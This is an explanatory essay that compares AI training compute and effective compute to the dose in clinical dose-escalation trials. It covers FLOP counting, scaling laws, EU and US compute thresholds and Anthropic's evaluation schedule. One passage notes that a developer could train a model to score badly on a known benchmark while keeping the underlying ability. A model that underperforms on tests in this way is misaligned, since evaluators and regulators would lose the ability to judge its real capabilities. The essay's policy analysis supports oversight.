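# Training compute and effective compute as the measure of dose in AI scaling

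## What a dose is in a trial, and what training compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, cites research estimating that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. Models became much more capable over the same period, and nobody can fully predict what the next one will be able to do. Some people therefore want developers to scale up in stages and test the model at each stage before continuing. The article lists "evaluation-gated scaling" among such policy proposals.

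A staged plan needs a quantity to raise, which in a drug trial is the dose. Training compute seems to be the natural counterpart in AI, but a model also improves through reinforcement learning after the main training phase, longer computation when it runs, and tools that people attach to it after release. How much of this improvement a count of training operations can capture, and whether correcting for better training methods helps, depends on what one needs from a dose. Medicine has an established practice on this point.

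### How a dose-escalation trial works

A phase 1 trial usually gives a new drug to people for the first time, mainly to find out how much they can safely take. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes how investigators should choose the starting dose. They use animal studies to find the highest exposure at which the animals showed no harm, and laboratory work to estimate the smallest exposure likely to have any effect in humans. They convert these into a human dose, then reduce it by a safety factor that allows for the novelty of the substance, the shape of its dose-response curve and doubts about the animal model. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the exposure at which the drug becomes pharmacologically active.

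The investigators then treat small groups, called cohorts, one dose level at a time. Usually one person in a cohort gets the drug first, and the rest wait until the investigators have seen how that person reacts. The investigators review each cohort's data before dosing the next. The protocol sets in advance the largest permitted ratio between one dose and the next, the maximum exposure, and the events that stop the trial. In healthy volunteers, a single serious reaction possibly linked to the drug is enough to stop dosing.

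*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 cancer trials published between 2020 and 2022 and found that about 74% used the 3+3 design. In this design, three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity (a side effect severe enough to count against the dose, by criteria fixed beforehand), three new patients receive the next dose up. If one of the three has one, three more patients receive the same dose. If two or more patients at a level have one, the dose is too high. The investigators then go back one level, add patients until six have been treated there, and declare it the maximum tolerated dose if no more than one of the six has had a dose-limiting toxicity.

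Cohorts this small miss a good deal. Suppose that a dose would cause a dose-limiting toxicity in a share p of all patients, and that patients respond independently. The 3+3 rule moves up to the next level if none of three is affected, or if one of the first three is and none of the next three:

$$P(\text{escalate}) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \cdot (1-p)^3$$

The rule escalates about 91% of the time when p is 10%, as it should, but it also escalates about 49% of the time when p is 30% and about 17% when p is 50%. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* describes a liver-cancer trial in which none of the first 12 patients, spread over three dose levels, had a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators took the top level, 0.75 mg/kg, as the tolerated dose and began enrolling a larger group at that dose. They lowered it to 0.6 mg/kg after two patients developed severely low platelet counts.

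Dose levels usually rise by ratios that shrink on the way up. The most popular scheme, the modified Fibonacci sequence, multiplies the dose by 2.00, then 1.67, then 1.50, then 1.33 for every later step, so a trial starting at 10 mg would go to about 20, 33, 50, 67 and 89 mg. In practice, trials follow the scheme loosely. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, checked 81 trials that claimed to use it. The median steps came close to the scheme, but in 13 trials at least one step was well above the planned one, by more than half in their example, and they concluded that the term was too vague to use. The rule against skipping levels is firmer. The design in *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) allows an increase of only one level at a time, even when the statistical model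 favours a jump of two or more.

These designs all assume that toxicity and efficacy rise with dose, typically along an S-shaped curve (Huber and Huber, 2019, *Innovation in Oncology Drug Development*). Simulations sometimes apply this assumption to each patient. In *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin*, a simulated patient who tolerated one dose would have tolerated any lower one, and a patient harmed at one dose would have been harmed at any higher one. Without the assumption, the procedure would fail, because a clean result at level four would no longer be evidence that level three was safe, and a bad result at level five would give no reason to avoid level six. The assumption also makes such small cohorts acceptable, since each level provides some information about its neighbours.

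### Five requirements for a dose variable

The following list does not come from any regulator. It is what the procedure above takes for granted about the quantity that investigators raise.

1. The experimenter sets it before exposure. A protocol names the next dose in milligrams before anyone swallows it, and so a review committee has something to refuse. A quantity that one can only read off afterwards may trigger a stop, but nobody can raise it by a planned step.
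2. It has the same meaning from one level to the next. Twenty milligrams is twice ten only if both come from a product of the same strength. The European Medicines Agency accordingly wants developers to have a defined reference material early on, against which to measure biological activity, and wants the material in the key animal studies to be representative of what the volunteers get.
3. More of it never means less effect. This is the assumption about shape. It allows flat stretches, and it rules out a curve that turns down.
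4. It captures all of the exposure. The milligrams in the syringe are a stand-in for what reaches the body, and the agency considers expected exposure the more relevant of the two when investigators compare humans with animals. Repeated doses can accumulate, and other medicines can interact with the drug. Some protocols define the dose at the far end from the start: in *Dose finding study for unilobar radioembolization using holmium-166 microspheres to improve resectability*, the levels run from 50 to 80 gray of radiation absorbed by healthy liver tissue, which the doctors estimate for each patient with a small scout dose.
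5. Equal ratios give roughly comparable steps. Doubling from 10 to 20 mg should be about as large a move, in its effects, as doubling from 40 to 80. Otherwise experience at the lower steps says little about how risky the next one is.

Real drugs meet these requirements imperfectly. The ratios in the Fibonacci scheme shrink because the fifth requirement fails near the toxic range, where the curve is steep. The agency advises smaller increments when the body handles a drug non-linearly, so that exposure grows faster than dose, and slower escalation when models of the drug's behaviour are of limited value. A quantity that falls somewhat short on one requirement can therefore still serve as a measure of dose if the steps are smaller and the observation longer, though this depends on how large the shortfall is and whether anyone can measure it.

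### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. The law-journal article compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

For a language model the count follows from how training works. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token by passing the text through its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked the cost out for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. On the way forward each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations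 for a model with N parameters. The way back, in which the computer works out how to adjust every parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and with D tokens in all

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the rule in this form, taking it from 2022 work by Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues wrote the number of tokens as batch size times training steps, which is equivalent if you count a text twice when the model reads it twice.

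Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 200 years to complete the training run. The developer knows both factors before the run starts, so the operation count meets the first requirement about as well as a dose in milligrams does.

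The formula is still a rule of thumb. N has to mean the parameters that each token passes through, which in some designs are only part of the model. The formula also drops a term for attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to earlier ones in the passage. In Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, the ratio of the dropped term to 2N is the passage length divided by twelve times the width of the model's internal layers. For a model 8,000 units wide that reads passages of 8,000 tokens, the term adds about 8%. For passages of 100,000 tokens, it would roughly double the count, unless the developer used a form of attention that needs less compute. If passage length changed between one model and the next, the error could be as large as a 2x escalation step.

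### The scaling law

A count of operations would be of interest mainly to accountants if it did not predict anything. Kaplan and colleagues showed that it did. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss: the model's average prediction error on text it had not seen, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Over about eight orders of magnitude in compute, the loss L followed a power law:

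$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.050$$

Here C_c is a constant that depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.05, or about 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power 20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

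If compute resembles a dose, it is because of this curve. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by the same factor whatever the starting amount, which fully meets the fifth requirement, and the loss falls with every increase in compute, which meets the third. A developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses, and predict the loss of a larger model before paying to train it.

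The law comes with conditions, though. It holds for compute that the developer has spent well, with model size and amount of text in the right proportion. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty, so two runs with the same number of FLOP can end at different losses. They also noted that the curve must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) traces how later studies added a constant for this, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, writes the result as

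$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Equal ratios of compute then remove equal shares of the excess above the floor, which is a smaller and smaller change in the loss itself as the floor comes near. Slopes differ from one experimental regime to another, and for that reason *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model. The search for the right formula is not over either: *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that one much-used equation for loss, convenient as it is for finding the best split between model size and data, often fits significantly worse than the alternatives.

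The larger reservation is that the curve's vertical axis shows prediction error, a technical quantity closer to the level of a drug in the blood than to the drug's effect on the patient. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on managing the risks of advanced models, uses "scaling hypothesis" for the expectation that scale will remain a main determinant of what models can do. It also warns that particular capabilities may change unexpectedly even while the training objective improves as predicted. The power law alone cannot show whether equal steps in compute give comparable steps in ability.

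### One model, from pretraining to scaffold

The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the example cover only pretraining, the long phase in which the model learns to predict text and the one that 6ND describes. Before that run, the developer will have trained smaller versions and perhaps abandoned a few attempts. It may also have used an existing model to write some of the training text (synthetic data).

Post-training follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks whose results a person, a program or another model can score, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning uses operations to produce the attempts as well as to learn from them, so each token the model learns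 from takes more than 6N operations, and more still if the developer discards many attempts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes these later phases as far less compute-intensive than pretraining. That description fits the models the paper considered better than it fits models that have since gone through long runs of reinforcement learning.

After release, a single user request takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, though according to the article all requests together can take several orders of magnitude more than training did. It matters more for a dose that the user, or the developer on the user's behalf, can use more compute on one request, by having the model reason at length before it answers or try the same problem many times and keep the best result. A developer can also get an equally capable system by using less compute in training and more at run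 time. People also build scaffolds, which are software that gives the model tools and memory or sets several copies of it to work together.

There is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes, and the two conventions in use give very different totals. Most published estimates count only the final pretraining run. The European Union's AI Act counts the cumulative compute of all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

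| Stage | Usual estimate | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs and abandoned runs | No | Not among the Act's examples |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Yes |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning before release | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning before release | No | Yes, by the general wording |
| Reasoning at run time | No | No |
| Scaffolds added after release | No | No |

The cumulative convention counts some exposure that the narrow one misses. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model's own run may use little compute. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the count for such a model includes the compute of the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The gaps in the last two rows of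 the table are harder to close, because nobody knows at the time of training how long users will let a model think or what software they will put around it. To include those stages, a developer would have to count something it does not control and cannot set beforehand, so the measure would meet the fourth requirement better but the first one less well.

### Three candidates for the dose

People who want to scale AI in stages can choose among three quantities. One is raw compute, the number of training operations counted under either convention above. A developer can set it in advance and an outsider can check it afterwards. It has trouble meeting the second requirement because training methods keep improving, so 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used with this year's method may produce a better model than the same number used with last year's. It is like a drug whose manufacturer makes each batch a little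 stronger without changing the label.

Effective compute corrects for that by measuring the training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match the model's performance. The 70-billion-parameter model's raw compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the reference method would need twice as many operations to do as well, the model's effective compute is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure is only as accurate as the comparison used to calculate it, and researchers have to run that comparison, or extrapolate it from smaller models, before they can use the figure to guide the next step.

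Using measured capability as the dose means grading a system by what it can do in tests instead of counting its inputs. A test can capture the combined effects of reinforcement learning, run-time reasoning and scaffolds, provided the testers use them. Cancer medicine has moved partway in this direction with targeted drugs, for which, as Huber and Huber describe, investigators may look for the dose that acts on the biological target instead of the highest dose that patients tolerate. But those investigators still choose a number of milligrams and then look at the target. Similarly, a developer chooses a training run and finds out the test score only afterwards.

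## The case for counting training compute as it is

Raw compute has the best-developed defence of the three candidates, written mostly by people who work on law and regulation. A regulator has to decide which AI models deserve attention before anyone knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a count of training operations is currently the most suitable measure for this. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the other of the two fullest defences, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, with Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Christoph Winter. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt work towards superintelligence, goes further and proposes that they ban training above a fixed count.

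### Why count operations

The main advantage of training compute for a staged plan is that the developer knows the count before the run begins. Companies calculate it anyway, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler point out that the developer can therefore take precautions from the start of the run, such as tightening security against theft while the model is still training. A capability test can't help at that stage because there is no finished model to test.

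Outsiders can also roughly check the count by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 33,000 chip-weeks, or ten weeks on 3,300 chips. Actual training would take more chip-weeks, since chips never run at full speed throughout. The company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the count without seeing the training data or the design. But it can't tell from chip-hours alone whether the chips were training the final model, training others that the customer discarded, or answering users' questions.

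The count is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer that wants to look harmless can train a model to do badly on a known benchmark while keeping the underlying ability. For a given design and training method, it can lower the operation count only by training less, which produces a weaker model. Using compute also avoids the need to agree on which tests matter. The European Commission gives this as a reason for using compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It thought it unfeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, and preferred one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

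The advantages of counting compute would not help if compute were unrelated to risk. Heim and Koessler rely on a chain of three correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. They concede that every link is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". If each link had a correlation of 0.9, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, and compute would account for roughly half of the variation in risk. That may be enough for choosing which models to examine first.

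The cost of a training run also rises with its compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, on assumptions they call optimistic, so a regulatory threshold at either level would not affect universities and small firms. This protection weakens over time, because the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

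### Where the law draws its lines

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

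The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not legally binding, add a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines again allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but is not general-purpose.

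The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that if the company cannot know or estimate the original count, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Because the one-third rule compares one model's compute with that of the model it came from, it is the nearest thing in the European scheme to a rule about escalation steps. However, a series of smaller modifications could avoid it. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total grows to 2.2 times the original without any of them exceeding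 the threshold.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the most significant change was to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, which are classified by their use and not their compute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects hundreds of models to cross the 10^25 threshold in the next few years and wants the EU to reconsider it, according to udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a Taiwanese news report from September 2026.

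American rules start ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until President Trump revoked it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a separate covered model, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and requires developers to count the compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, also uses 10^26.

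*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIRI, proposes much lower thresholds. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, as *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) explains.

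| Rule or proposal | FLOP | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Model normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate and report |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, heavier for the largest companies |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and incident-reporting duties for the largest companies |
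| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10^23 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban |

To enforce these limits, the coalition would track chips and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold undetected but would struggle to reach the 10^24 ban. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities to distinguish training from running existing models.

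The proposed thresholds are guesses, and the people who propose them admit it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low threshold. It is just below the training compute they cite for some existing models, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give thresholds would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

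### A filter or a dose

Most advocates of raw compute claim only that it makes a good filter for deciding which models to examine. They don't claim that it shows an experimenter how far the next step goes beyond the last one, which a dose has to do. Heim and Koessler want it as an "initial filter", after which evaluations and risk assessments determine what safety measures a model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that lawmakers use the measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, and grants that it does so imperfectly. Some critics also accept this limited use. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts thresholds as a temporary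 means of getting a few large companies to talk to the government, but not for any rule that puts real costs on developers.

A filter based on training compute can tolerate large counting errors, because they misclassify only models near the threshold, and the examination that follows can correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler likewise note that the details of how one counts are not critical, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. When compute is instead used as a dose that rises in steps of 2x, a 2x counting error is as large as a step.

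Their advice on what to count depends on the same tolerance. They would count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in any ordinary case they knew of. They also thought it impractical to recount for every fine-tuned version. Leaving out 1% of a dose would do no harm, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so a count that omits it may miss most of what changed between two models.

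MIRI's 10^24 limit is a cap, most like the maximum exposure in a drug trial's protocol. A cap relies more on the compute count than a filter does, because no examination follows that could show the number to be wrong. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, as methods improve, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms. This is like fixing a drug's strength so that a dose in milligrams keeps its meaning.

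Heim and Koessler come close to treating compute as a dose in one passage. They consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, tied to the largest run to date or to a point one order of magnitude below it, as a way to keep a filter up to date. None of these advocates has proposed barring any run more than twice the size of the largest one regulators have examined, which would be an escalation rule in raw compute.

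They advise regulators against using effective compute because researchers have not agreed on a performance measure, nobody can calculate it reliably before training, and outsiders would need confidential information to check it. They think it is suitable for use inside a company, for instance in deciding when to run safety tests. A developer scaling up its own models is in that position, so many of the reasons for regulators to count raw training compute matter little in its case.

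### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls compute thresholds in their current form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

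These examples compare parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. Llama-3 8B would have used as much compute as Falcon if Meta had trained it on about 22 times as much text as Falcon. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so Falcon took roughly five times the compute but performed worse. Hooker's point therefore holds for compute too, at least between models from different developers and years.

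Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress, not a way to evade the rules, and that at any given time, more compute still means more capability for the same method. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Both replies support using training compute to select models for regulation, provided that regulators update the threshold now and then. But they support it as a measure of dose only for comparing models that share a method.

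Hooker also objects that operation counts don't measure how a model performs. Two models with the same count would fall into the same risk class even if only one had received safety training. This should worry a regulator who grades risk by the count, but investigators in a drug trial normally record dose and harm separately. They record a ten-milligram dose as ten milligrams whether or not the patient also takes something for the side effects.

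Hooker's objection about what happens after pretraining is harder to answer. She cites an estimate that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and picking the best of many answers can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute without adding to the count. Heim and Koessler respond that regulators should set the threshold by what finished products can do, and could add a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for later improvements. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow of MIRI's programme, reached a similar view about run-time compute, which in his data weakens training thresholds without breaking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless lists run-time reasoning, distillation and cheap fine-tuning among the ways in which thresholds erode. A filter can tolerate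 a 10x margin if regulators accept examining some harmless models, but a 10x uncertainty is a bigger problem for a measure of dose, because it covers more than three doublings.

Finally, Hooker argued that lawmakers had defined FLOP so loosely that developers could manipulate it. Nobody had settled, for example, how to count a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network, or a system that combines several models. A developer could also avoid the lower American threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences just under half of its training data. Lawmakers have since closed some of these gaps with the European one-third rule and California's instruction to include later modifications. Loose definitions matter less to a developer that counts for its own purposes, since it can pick one convention and keep to it.

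Hooker recommends replacing the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures. This might well be a better filter, but it could not serve as a measure of dose, because the same training run would score differently depending on what other companies released that year.

### Counts that nobody publishes

Outsiders often do not know a model's raw compute count. Scher and colleagues charted the training compute of notable models in late 2025, but public data allowed confident estimates for only some. The two models they name as just above their limit, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both have publicly available weights. The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 have generally not disclosed their counts.

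When developers don't publish their training compute, other developers lose out, as do people who want to plot capability against compute across the field. The developer has its own logs, and a European regulator need not be much affected, since providers must notify the Commission when they cross 10^25 floating-point operations. A medical team starting a trial of a known drug can read at what dose an earlier team ran into trouble, but a company that wants to learn from a competitor's last increase in compute usually cannot find out how large it was. Publishing a raw count would at least reveal less than publishing effective compute, which, as Heim and Koessler note, could expose how far a company's algorithms have advanced.

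### The raw count against the five requirements

Raw compute best meets the requirement that the experimenter set the quantity before exposure. The developer can fix the pretraining count to within a few percent and set a budget for reinforcement learning, though it cannot know in advance how many attempts it will discard.

Training compute does fairly well on the requirement that a higher dose should never produce a weaker effect. Loss falls as compute rises, and capabilities mostly improve. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, though performance on some of them recovered with further scaling. Such a dip would mislead a tester who took a poor score at one level of compute as a sign that the ability was absent and would stay absent at higher levels.

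Multiplying training compute by the same factor gives comparable steps in loss, which follows a power law, but abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and that the score rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Raw compute does worst at capturing the whole exposure, because even the cumulative convention leaves out whatever users add at run time.

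Constant meaning is the one requirement a developer can do something about. The same article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a run with twice the raw compute of one nine months earlier has about four times the effective compute. A developer could avoid this by keeping its data, design and training method fixed over several increases in compute, as Kaplan and colleagues largely did when they measured the scaling law on small models. At the frontier, it would have to give up every improvement its researchers found along the way, while competitors kept theirs.

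## The case for counting effective compute

A developer that keeps changing its training method can still get a meaningful count of compute by multiplying the raw count by a factor for how good the method is, which gives effective compute. In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each undertook, with varying firmness, to test models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set ratio. None of them called effective compute a dose, and Anthropic (2023) modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. But Anthropic's testing schedule resembles a dose-escalation protocol more closely than anything the defenders of raw compute have proposed. Anthropic also revised the schedule publicly and gave reasons, so outsiders can see what problems it ran into.

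### What the term means

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the company defines effective compute in a footnote, as a metric based on scaling trends that accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. An increase of K means that a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks by as much as if the company had kept the baseline model's method and multiplied its training compute by K. As a formula, with C for raw training compute and e for algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference method:

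$$E = C \times e, \qquad K = \frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}}$$

The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, serves as the baseline. If its developer trains a successor with 1.5 times the FLOP and a method three times as efficient, raw compute rises to about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the EU's 10^25 threshold if only pretraining is counted. Effective compute rises 4.5x, to about 2.8 × 10^25. A developer that tests at every 4x increase in effective compute has to test this model, while one that tests at every 4x increase in raw compute could increase raw compute by another factor of 2.7 before testing.

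The hard part is finding e. In principle, a developer fits the scaling law to small models that use the reference method, trains a model with the new method, and uses the fit to estimate how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach the same loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a 4x increase in effective compute lowers the loss by about 6.7%. Because the exponent is so small, a 1% error in the measured loss throws off the estimate of K by about 22%.

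The definition has also shifted. In 2023 Anthropic described effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as test loss. From 2024 its definition referred to a pretrained model, which leaves out fine-tuning. The company planned to measure performance on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, relevant to the dangers it was watching for, and called the choice of method an open research question. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Google estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the 6ND formula if the amount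 of text grows in proportion to the model, since the square root of 6 is about 2.45.

### Anthropic's first schedule

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, for abilities that would require the next level of safeguards. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

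Anthropic worried that a model could pass a danger threshold between one test and the next. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and serious testing takes a long time because the testers probably have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic therefore designed tests to give a warning at a capability level about 6x in effective compute below the one that concerned it. If a model just misses triggering the warning at one test and its effective compute has grown 4x by the next, training can continue by a further factor of 1.5 while the testers work before it reaches the 6x limit.

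This margin also has to cover gains from fine-tuning and tools between tests. Anthropic later estimated, informally, that these post-training enhancements add about 3x a year in effective compute, or 1.3x over three months. A model that gained nearly 4x in effective compute and had nearly three months of enhancements would be about 5.3x beyond its last test, still within the margin.

Version 1.0 also assigned a model to the next safety level if it already had the dangerous abilities or would gain them through further post-training costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For the example model, that limit would be about 6 × 10^22 FLOP if cost is proportional to the number of operations. The reasoning was that a thief could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning for less than that, so testers had to assess what the model could do without safety training.

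If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been set too cautiously. If it had, the company would write new tests and publish the change before resuming training. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already crossed it, the company would lock down access to the weights (the trained parameters) and consider deleting them. Like a clinical trial protocol, the policy had a stopping rule and a safety margin. Anthropic also suggested that it might test at every 2x increase in effective compute at higher safety levels, much as cancer trials use smaller dose increases as the dose rises.

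The 4x figure is how far Anthropic let a model grow before it had to be tested, unlike a dose in a trial, which investigators choose and then give. The schedule allowed a training run to reach 16x the previous model, provided the company stopped to test on the way.

### What changed in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It found that the latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer, because the available techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were still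 improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published with the review, kept the 4x trigger but extended the three-month rule to six months. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. The new version also dropped the 6x buffer and the 1% budget. Anthropic said that such specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely what buffer a model needs. The policy instead required testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to forecast informally how further training and elicitation would change the results.

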